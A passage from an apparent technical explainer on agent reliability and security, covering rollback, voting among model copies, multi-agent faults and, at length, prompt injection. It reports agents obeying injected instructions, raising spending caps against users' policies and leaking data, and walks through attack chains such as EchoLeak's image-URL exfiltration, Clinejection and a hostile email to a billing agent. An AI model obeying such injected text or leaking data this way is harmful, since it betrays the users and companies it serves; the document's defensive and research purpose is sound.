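4. It adds the notes from this rewind and all earlier ones to the context, and the agent continues from there.

AgentRewind restores only the agent's working folder to an earlier state. It does not undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in the state of outside programs. For example, it could restore a draft of Maria's confirmation, but it could not reverse her charge.

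The researchers tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. The agent could not see the list of requirements, but after each failed submission it learned the first requirement it had not met. A run ended when the agent completed the task or failed the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

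| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a safety review of each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, including six deliberately broken ones that it had to leave unchanged. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite the broken files. The agent that continued from that point could not recreate the originals. The agent that restarted got them back but lost its repairs to the library each time, and failed 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs and finished the task.

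The safety review was a weak baseline because the reviewer was a model with 4 billion parameters, and the harness blocked an action whenever it couldn't parse the reviewer's reply. The low scores probably reflect this reviewer more than review in general. In a fairer comparison, the researchers copied 50 failed runs and let the agent retry each one with and without the ability to rewind. The agent recovered 15 runs with rewinding and 4 without it.

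The main results probably overstate the benefit for other work. The same team built the 82 tasks, which include many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, agents completed 83.1% of the 89 tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% by continuing, a difference of four tasks. The agents also received a reliable notice whenever their work was wrong, which a billing agent would rarely get.

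The team tested GPT-5.4 with each part removed in turn to see which ones mattered. The completion rate fell from 87.8% to 65.9% without restoring the context, to 51.2% without the notes, and to 43.9% without restoring the files. An agent that rewound its context but not its files therefore did worse than one that never rewound.

A more controlled experiment supports this. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had just changed a database, then altered the history, the database or both. Two models took over, and they completed more tasks when the history matched the database. When the change was in the database, they completed 49% of tasks if the history recorded a success and 38% if it recorded a failure. When the change was missing, they completed 28% after a recorded success and 45% after a recorded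 failure.

In another of their tests, an agent had saved a wrong value. When they rewrote the history to show that it had saved the right one, its later accuracy fell from 50% to 44%. A truthful note about the error raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content. So if the company rolls the billing agent back to a point before a charge, the harness should add a note that the charge went through, with the receipt number.

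### When a restored agent repeats its mistake

A rollback can also restore the cause of the failure. Mainly for this reason, a restore would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions.

The notes in AgentRewind are meant to prevent this, and the large drop without them suggests they help. But an agent can choose the wrong checkpoint or write a misleading note. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that failed to clean a cloth because it was already holding a hand towel. It twice went back to a point where it still held the towel. It noted that an action was known to fail, then took it anyway. Repeated failures also added false claims to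 its notes.

Retrying alone recovers few failed runs. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), rolling back and trying again fixed 16% of 55 wrong runs. When the agent also learned where the error was, the success rate over all 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%, and no correct run became wrong.

Agents may need training to use a rewind well. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TRAVEL BACK TO MOVE FORWARD*, gave an untrained agent a rewind action on four sets of puzzles and simulated tasks, and its success rate fell slightly on all four. They then trained a model with a reward for useful notes,

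*r* = *v*⁺ − *v*⁻

where *v*⁻ is the progress made on the abandoned path and *v*⁺ is the progress made after the rewind. On Minesweeper, the trained model won 58.8% of games without rewinding, 63.5% with it, and 95.3% with up to three attempts. The best rival method reached 70.8% with three attempts. Minesweeper is an unusually favourable case, since an agent that hits a mine learns where it is. The untrained agents also had to decide for themselves when to rewind, whereas AgentRewind's agents got a prompt to consider it after every failed submission, which may explain why those agents gained so much without training.

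Rewinding can be slow as well. *HerAgent* (2026) describes an agent that sets up software environments. Repairing the failed step took 0.6 to 4.9 minutes, while rolling back and repeating the later steps took 10 to 38 minutes. The agent therefore tries a local repair first and rolls back only if an earlier step caused the failure.

### Payments and permissions after a rollback

Besides repeating payments, a rollback can make permissions usable again after the agent has already used them. Suppose a manager approves one refund, the agent issues it, and the harness then restores an earlier checkpoint, so the approval looks unused. In both of Zheng and colleagues' trials, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted it again. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

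Their proposed defence, ACRFence, is a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a small LLM compares each new request with the log. It ignores details that naturally vary, such as times and reference numbers, and looks at those that express the intention, such as the amount and the recipient. ACRFence then responds in one of three ways:

- If the new request means the same as an earlier one, it returns the stored result and doesn't repeat the action.
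- If the request differs in meaning, it blocks the action, shows the agent the earlier one, and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of the run.
- If the request would reuse a spent permission, it warns the agent before the attempt.

Zheng and colleagues have not yet built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the comparison would be wrong. Mistakes in either direction would cost money. If Maria owes 180 dollars on each of two invoices, the LLM might take the second charge for a repeat of the first and return the old receipt, leaving the second invoice unpaid. For payments, an idempotency key is simpler and safer, as long as the harness stores it outside the state it rolls back. ACRFence would be more useful for services that don't accept keys, such as many email services.

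### What happens in practice

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) searched public records for evidence of recovery in 38 agent systems available for general use and 12 research systems. It found 128 reports of someone using a recovery mechanism in a real run. The run recovered fully in 19 reports and partly in 54, while recovery failed in 45 and the outcome was unclear in 10. Resuming from a checkpoint led to a full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and rolling back did in 1 of 15. One user of the coding tool Aider lost their own unsaved changes when they undid a bad edit by the agent.

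These numbers shouldn't be read as failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the evidence from users came only from GitHub issues. People usually file those when something breaks, so successful recoveries are probably missing. Logs had the best record, with no outright failures in 25 reports and 7 full recoveries to which they contributed, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it by hand.

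None of the 38 systems offered a way to compensate for an agent's actions in outside services. Three of the research systems had tested compensation, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using it in real work. A company that builds its billing agent on one of the available systems would have to write and test its own refund procedure.

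## Using repeated attempts and votes to outweigh errors

A rollback gives an agent another attempt after a mistake. A harness can also have the model make a decision several times before acting, then use the majority answer. Suppose the model misreads one invoice amount in a hundred. If the harness had it read each amount three times and the errors were independent, at least two of the three readings would be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

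### Copies that fail together

Engineers call repeating work to outvote errors redundancy. Hardware designers run the same calculation on several machines and take the majority result. Chen and Avižienis applied the idea to software as N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the majority output is used. The benefit depends on the copies failing independently. If three copies each misread 1% of invoices, and they all misread the same ones, the error rate after voting is still 1%.

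Knight and Leveson tested this condition in 1986 with 27 programmers, whose programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs had the same bug, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

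Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but about a third of the groups still failed, typically on more than 400 inputs, because two of their members shared a bug.

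### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to individual steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Because errors compound, a model that gets 1% of moves wrong has almost no chance of finishing.

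Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. It splits the task so that each model call makes one move. The model receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it returns the next move and the new position.
2. It discards any answer that is too long or wrongly formatted, and asks again.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.

The effect of the vote is easiest to calculate if there is only one possible wrong answer. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*. If the right answer wins after *j* wrong votes, it has *j* + *k* votes, and that exact sequence has probability *p*ʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʲ. Now turn every right vote in the sequence into a wrong one and the reverse. The wrong answer wins instead, and the new sequence has probability *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The original sequence is more likely by a factor of (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ, whatever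 *j* is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so this factor gives the odds that the right answer wins:

probability that the right answer wins = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the odds of a correct step are 99³ to 1, so a step fails about once in a million. A task of 1,000 steps then succeeds with probability 0.999, compared with 0.00004 without voting. Raising *k* by one multiplies the odds by 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

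Small steps also keep the cost of voting down. If each call had to produce many moves, two samples would rarely match exactly, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

MAKER solved the whole puzzle without an error, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before it answers. The model got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so a lead of three votes was enough. The run took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million calls. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by estimating the cost of the full run from each candidate's price and error rate. They estimate that this choice saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models, including one that made fewer errors.

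The errors were nearly independent. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong, but in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain. Discarding suspect answers removed some of these cases. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, so length was a useful warning sign.

One move needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. The wrong votes split between two answers because the model wrote the resulting position in two ways. If the harness had compared only the moves, the wrong votes would all have counted for one answer, which would have been harder to outvote.

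### Tasks without a known plan

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt contained the full strategy, every step had the same form, and a short program could have solved it. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to test execution separately from planning. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's summary of the work, also describes MAKER as executing a known plan.

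In a preliminary experiment, the model also had to break the task down itself, and the system voted on the proposed breakdowns. The system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication also splits neatly into steps, so this is only a small step towards ordinary work. Maria's request to pay one invoice has a predictable sequence of steps, but a dispute that spans a year of invoices may not, because each record can change which one the agent should read next.

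Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one. In the two-answer case, a model that is right 40% of the time would be right only 23% of the time after a vote with *k* = 3. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the same effect when there are many possible answers. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the errors are spread across different wrong answers, but if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to choose it.

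### Models that share mistakes

Strong models often repeat the same mistakes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each question on a law school admission test. On a set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers. When the model got a question wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer all five times.

Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more likely to repeat. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a mathematics benchmark, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also left 2.7 times fewer problems on which most samples were wrong or the vote was in doubt. Voting removed about a quarter of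 the remaining errors on that benchmark with or without reasoning, so reasoning did not make voting less useful overall.

Even a small correlation limits what extra votes can add. If γ is the correlation between any two votes, *Odds Law* (2026) gives the number of independent votes that *n* correlated ones are worth as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten.

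Voting among different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, and that even models from different companies can agree on nearly all of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

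Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all the models are wrong on a share β of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models were all wrong on 5.2%, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen also found that a group of varied models beat a group of similar models of equal quality. A company that wants votes from several models should therefore test whether they fail on different emails, rather than assume they do because they have different makers.

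### What the billing agent can put to a vote

Copies of an agent need to vote on a charge before any of them makes it. If three copies of the billing agent each charged Maria's card, she would pay three times, and a later vote would not reverse the charges. The harness should instead ask the model three times for its next tool call, compare the proposals, and send the winning call once, with a single idempotency key.

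| Question | What the copies vote on | What the vote would miss |
|---|---|---|
| What does Maria want? | Payment, dispute or something else | An email that every copy misreads |
| What should the agent charge? | Invoice number, amount and card | A wrong amount from the accounts system |
| What should the confirmation contain? | Amount and receipt number in the draft | A wrong receipt number in the context |
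| Did a timed-out charge go through? | Nothing useful | No copy has the information |

The harness has to compare the content of the proposed tool calls, because two correct calls may be written differently. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting over five samples raised the score on a benchmark of tool calls by only 0.5 percentage points, partly for this reason. For a charge, the harness can compare the invoice number, the amount and the card, and ignore any comment the model attaches.

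It also has to decide how many copies must agree. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that whether unanimity is the safest rule depends on when the copies err together. Suppose a copy occasionally objects to a sound charge, but every copy approves a plausible but wrong invoice. Unanimous approval is then weaker evidence than it seems. The billing agent could sensibly send split votes to a clerk, without treating a unanimous vote as proof.

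If the accounts system gives the wrong amount, every copy of the model will probably vote for it, because running more copies adds no new information about the invoice. Checking the amount against a second source, such as Maria's email, would help the agent more than extra votes.

### Giving later stages the original problem

Some companies divide work into stages, each handled by a different agent that passes its result to the next. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether later stages can repair an early mistake. They use "re-derivability" to mean how much of its required information a stage can work out again from the original problem.

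Their pipeline solved 120 mathematics problems in four stages, which extracted the facts, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. Normally, each later stage received only the previous stage's output. The researchers inserted a false step and a wrong answer at the first stage, then gave the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages.

With Qwen3-14B, accuracy after the fault was 21% when none of the three later stages saw the problem and 60% when all of them did. Showing it to only the next stage raised accuracy to 53%, so most of the benefit came from the first repair. All four models improved, by 23 to 39 percentage points. To check whether the longer prompt explained the gain, the team replaced the problem's words with blanks, and most of the gain disappeared.

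Passing along the full history of earlier outputs did not replace access to the original problem, because the history contained the mistake. An extra agent that inspected the work also needed to see the original problem. An inspector with access to the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points more than one without. The inspector without access changed no answers on the two Qwen3 models and made a healthy pipeline worse on the other two models.

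These results are also evidence against splitting up work by default. With Qwen3-14B and no faults, the strict pipeline was right on 57% of problems, while a single call was right on 83%. A three-stage version did about as well as a single call, but no version reliably did better. MAKER's steps avoided this loss of accuracy because each call received everything needed to choose its move.

The study used small models with reasoning switched off, one kind of fault, and problems with a single right answer, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to other settings, though the mechanism probably does. For example, if one agent reads Maria's email and passes on invoice number 4471 when she wrote 4417, the agent that prepares the charge can catch the error only if it also sees her email.

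### Teams with a faulty member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in a team unreliable and measured the effect on performance in programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by 23.7% in teams that passed work down a line, by 10.5% in teams whose members all talked to each other, and by 5.5% in teams with a leader, who usually saw several versions of the answer and could compare them.

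Telling agents to challenge each other and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. Bu and colleagues note that this inspector could read the chat history, including the task, which may be why it worked. The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Only two systems represented each structure, so other differences between the systems may explain part of the ranking.

A faulty agent does more damage if it can set the weight of its own vote. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), one of seven agents gave wrong answers and always claimed full confidence. When the agents weighted votes by stated confidence, average accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 69% to 14%. When each agent scored the others' answers and ignored the worst, accuracy stayed at about 70%. If no agent is hostile, weighting votes may not be worth the trouble.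 Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat a plain count of votes.

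## How hostile text takes control of an agent

Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent obeys text that it should have treated as data. Having copies of a model vote may not stop it, because voting helps when the copies make different mistakes, and an attacker can write one email that misleads them all. The attacker can also keep revising the email until it works.

### Kinds of hostile text

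The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many people now confuse it with jailbreaking. Jailbreaking means talking a model into output that its maker trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for napalm. Developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection, because they consider an embarrassing answer the model maker's problem.

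| Kind | Example at the billing company |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | A customer talks the company's chatbot into writing something offensive |
| Direct prompt injection | A customer types into the chat window that the agent should drop its rules on refunds |
| Indirect prompt injection | The agent opens an email as part of its normal work, and the email contains an order to the agent |
| Misinformation | An email falsely states that the customer has already paid |
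| Poisoned tool data | Someone tampers with the accounts system, so that a $180 invoice shows $1,800 |

An agent that receives misinformation or poisoned data still follows the company's instructions but works from a false fact. A filter that deleted every command from incoming text would miss both. The same text can also contain both false facts and commands. For example, a tampered invoice might include an order to the agent in its notes field.

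In the first attacks, users typed hostile instructions directly into the model. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) described how a user could give a model a new goal or extract the developer's hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, showed that other people could also attack a model by placing instructions in content it would later retrieve. Hidden text on a web page, for example, made a chatbot override its rules. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, note that this attack worked on several applications already in use. This kind of attack matters more for agents than for chatbots because agents routinely read text from strangers and can act on it.

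### Why the model has no firm boundary

The harness joins the company's instructions, the list of tools and the customer's email into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates each new token from the whole sequence. Harnesses usually put markers around each part to show where it came from, and developers train models to give the company's part more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and although training makes the model tend to follow them, nothing inside it guarantees that it will. Attackers exploit this by imitating the markers or by writing text that looks like the model's own reasoning.

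Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which a visitor types database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never reads the data as code. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that ordinary language has no fixed structure to check in this way.

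An agent would still be vulnerable if every piece of text were correctly labelled as data or instructions. Maria's email is data, but it also contains a request that the agent should act on, so the company can't tell the model to ignore all requests in emails. The agent has to judge which requests a sender is entitled to make. For example, Maria may ask to pay her own invoice but not ask for another customer's. The model bases that judgement on text that an attacker can partly write.

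### A hostile email to the billing agent

Suppose an attacker wants Maria's billing details. The attack could go like this:

1. The attacker emails a routine question about an invoice. Further down, the email contains a passage that poses as a new company procedure and calls for details from Maria's account in the reply.
2. The model requests the email, and the harness appends all of it to the context.
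3. The model treats the passage as part of its instructions and looks up Maria's invoice.
4. The model writes a confirmation that includes her details, and the mail service sends it to the attacker.

Every tool call in this run is well formed and succeeds, so the harness receives no error message. The agent's closing note may look normal too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which an attack usually counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave no sign of it. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times.

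Willison explains the theft by a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The billing agent has all three, because it looks up invoices, reads emails from anyone, and sends confirmations. An agent that can load images from the web can also send data out by putting it in the address of an image on the attacker's server, which will record it.

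Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but not every kind of harm. The hostile email could still get the agent to charge Maria's card for somebody else's invoice. That attack requires only untrusted content and a tool with side effects, and no private data has to leave the company.

### Why retries and votes don't protect the agent

The formula for pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, also applies to an attacker, who can ignore a failure and send another email. Even if an agent resists 99% of attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts and a 95% chance in 300.

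Real attempts are not independent. Across the competition's 13 models, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Against the most resistant model, about 0.5% of 12,000 attempts succeeded. If participants had spread those attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, and each attempt had had the same chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Some scenarios therefore seem much harder to break than the formula predicts, while others are broken repeatedly.

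For every model, total successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and the participants did not run out of attacks that worked. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT families.

A majority vote among copies of an agent does not protect against hostile text that fools each copy at least half the time. If the text fools each copy half the time, it also fools a majority half the time, so the extra copies add nothing. If it fools each copy 80% of the time, it fools a majority of three copies about 90% of the time, so a single copy would be slightly safer.

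Mixing different models is not a reliable defence either, because attacks often work on more than one model. One group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had broken the most resistant model worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken the least resistant models rarely worked on the most resistant ones, so an attacker would do best to test attacks on a resistant model before sending them to the target company.

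The competition made attacks easier because participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they were trying to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. A stranger who emails the billing agent knows less, and a clerk might notice a hundred unusual emails.

### Measuring attacks and usefulness together

A test of an agent's resistance to hostile text should also measure its usefulness, because an agent that never opened an email would resist every attack in one but be useless. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built AgentDojo to measure both. It simulates services such as email, banking and travel booking, and contains 97 user tasks and 629 security tests.

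Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants a transfer to another account. AgentDojo places the attack in something the agent will read on the way, such as the bill. When the run ends, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see what happened. This gives three figures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it
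- utility under attack, the share of security tests in which it still completes the user's task
- attack success rate, the share of security tests in which it achieves the attacker's goal

The last two percentages don't have to add up to 100%. An agent can pay the bill and also make the attacker's transfer, or it can become confused and do neither. The first outcome is probably worse for the billing company, because a customer whose invoice is paid has no reason to complain.

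AgentDojo uses tasks and tools that its designers chose, so it leaves out much of what an agent might read elsewhere. Its results also depend on which attacks the testers include. A model can look safe when tested against old attacks even if a determined person could still break it.

### Whether more capable models resist better

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 19 models in a more open setting, where agents could run any command inside isolated computers. It combined 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or sorting files, with 56 attacks hidden in places like file names, settings and program output. Of the 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 had no added defence.

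Without a defence, the average attack success rate across models was 19.6% when judged by an LLM and 15.4% when measured by code that checked for concrete effects, such as a changed password file. The models almost never refused outright.

The OpenAI models show how loosely resistance follows capability:

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success, LLM judge | Attack success, code |
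|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 completed the same share of tasks, but the judge found twice as many successful attacks on GPT-5 as on GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often treated the attacker's instructions as a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

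Weak models may avoid some harm because they fail to do what the attacker wants. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the code counted fewer than half as many successful attacks as the judge did. When Nguyen and colleagues read a sample of such disagreements, they found that the agent had usually adopted the attacker's goal but failed to achieve it. For GPT-5, the two counts nearly match. A capable model may recognise more attacks, but when it is fooled, it can carry out the attacker's goal.

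Across 16 of the models, attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were therefore slightly harder to attack, but capability would account for only about 8% of the variation, and with so few models the link could easily be chance. In the competition, attack success had a similar correlation with scores on a test of graduate-level science, −0.31 across 13 models, which is also too weak to rule out chance.

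The evidence that more capable models resist attacks better is stronger within families of models. In the competition, the larger Claude models resisted more attacks than the smaller ones, and in INFUSE, the same held for Llama and Gemma. Among the Qwen models, the smaller ones resisted more, although the smallest was also the newest. A company's later or larger models may also have had more safety training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of capability. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw ability, which fits both sets of results.

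The lowest attack success rate in INFUSE, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that hit a spending limit and stopped early, so it doesn't show that the model resisted the attacks. The judge also probably missed many successful attacks. In a sample that people also labelled, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they saw the agent comply, though the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases.

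The harness also mattered. When the researchers replayed 456 successful combinations of task and attack in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, only 22% worked. Part of that drop may be luck, because some attacks that had worked once would have failed on a second try in any harness. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026. Still, a company that moves its billing agent to a more capable model has little reason to assume the new model will be harder to fool.

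### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's emails, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the data got out:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The email contained instructions worded as if they were for the employee, and it never mentioned an AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts let it through.
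2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email covered many office topics, which made it likely to match a question.
3. Following the instructions, the model picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
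4. The employee's browser tried to load the image. The page allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. That service contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data.

The employee clicked nothing and saw at most a broken image. The attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and retrieved files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and found no sign that anyone had used the attack on customers.

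Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began to strip such links and images from incoming messages, and reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside emails in some contexts. Willison lists more than a dozen earlier attacks on other companies' products, which the vendors also mostly fixed by closing the route through which the data had left. This blocks the known attack, but the model remains just as likely to follow instructions in an email. In June 2026, Microsoft registered another critical flaw in Copilot, which researchers at Varonis had found. According to The Next Web, one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address could have exposed an employee's emails, calendar and files.

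### The altered Cline release

Researchers were the first to find the flaw in the EchoLeak case, but somebody else appears to have found the one in Cline, a popular coding agent, before it was fixed.

Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort the issues, or problem reports, that people posted on the project's public page. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) explains that the agent ran whenever anyone opened an issue, that its prompt included the issue's title, and that it could run commands and write files. A stranger could therefore put an instruction in a title and have the agent carry it out.

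The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out what an attacker could do from there. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how an attacker could combine the injection with two ordinary weaknesses to get the token for publishing new versions of Cline. One weakness let an attacker alter saved files that the project's other automated jobs would reuse, and the other was in how the project handled its credentials. Khan says in a statement collected by the AI Incident Database that he tested the attack only on a copy of the project.

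According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, another user posted an issue containing an injected instruction on 28 January 2026. Khan wrote to Cline, got no answer, and published his findings on 9 February. The developers removed the vulnerable automation about half an hour later. On 17 February, someone used the publishing token to release an altered version of Cline.

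The altered version installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of people who updated. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) notes that OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project and that the rest of the release was unchanged. The developers took about eight hours to publish a clean version and revoke the token. By then, people had downloaded the altered version around 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The harm was mild, but whoever held the token could have released far more harmful code.

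Snyk attributes the release to the flaw that Khan described. Since the vulnerable automation was gone before the release, the attacker probably stole the token earlier, perhaps through the January issues. The repair on 9 February fixed the flaw but left the stolen token valid for another eight days. The billing company would face the same problem after an injection, because deleting the hostile email would not cancel a charge or make a leaked password safe again.

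### Demonstrations and real attacks

Most of the evidence about prompt injection comes from people who wanted to find flaws before criminals did. One demonstration involved a case similar to the billing agent's. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) sent a customer of the online bank Bunq €0.02, with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and presented a personalised phishing message. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports another test, in which researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and raised spending caps.

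Demonstrations don't establish how often people attempt such attacks, but there is now some evidence of real ones. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails found by the security company Barracuda that were designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals have also begun to develop tools for such attacks.

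Finding a hostile page or email proves that someone attempted an attack, but not that any agent obeyed. The companies that report these attempts also sell protection against them. The Cline release is stronger evidence of harm because thousands of people downloaded software they had not asked for. However, its link to the injected issue is inferred from the timing and the known flaw.

Injected instructions can come from legitimate companies as well as criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts requesting local data and the agents' own instructions. The company had used the prompts to counter abuse of its services.

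## Training and filtering models to resist hostile text

The most direct defence against a hostile email is to make the agent less likely to obey it. Developers can change the prompt, train the model, or add a second model that screens what the agent reads. All three depend on a model judging text correctly.

### Marking and ranking text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. For example, the harness could put an unusual character between the words of every incoming email, and the company could instruct the model to treat text marked this way as data. A simpler method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's task after the untrusted text so that the model reads the task last.

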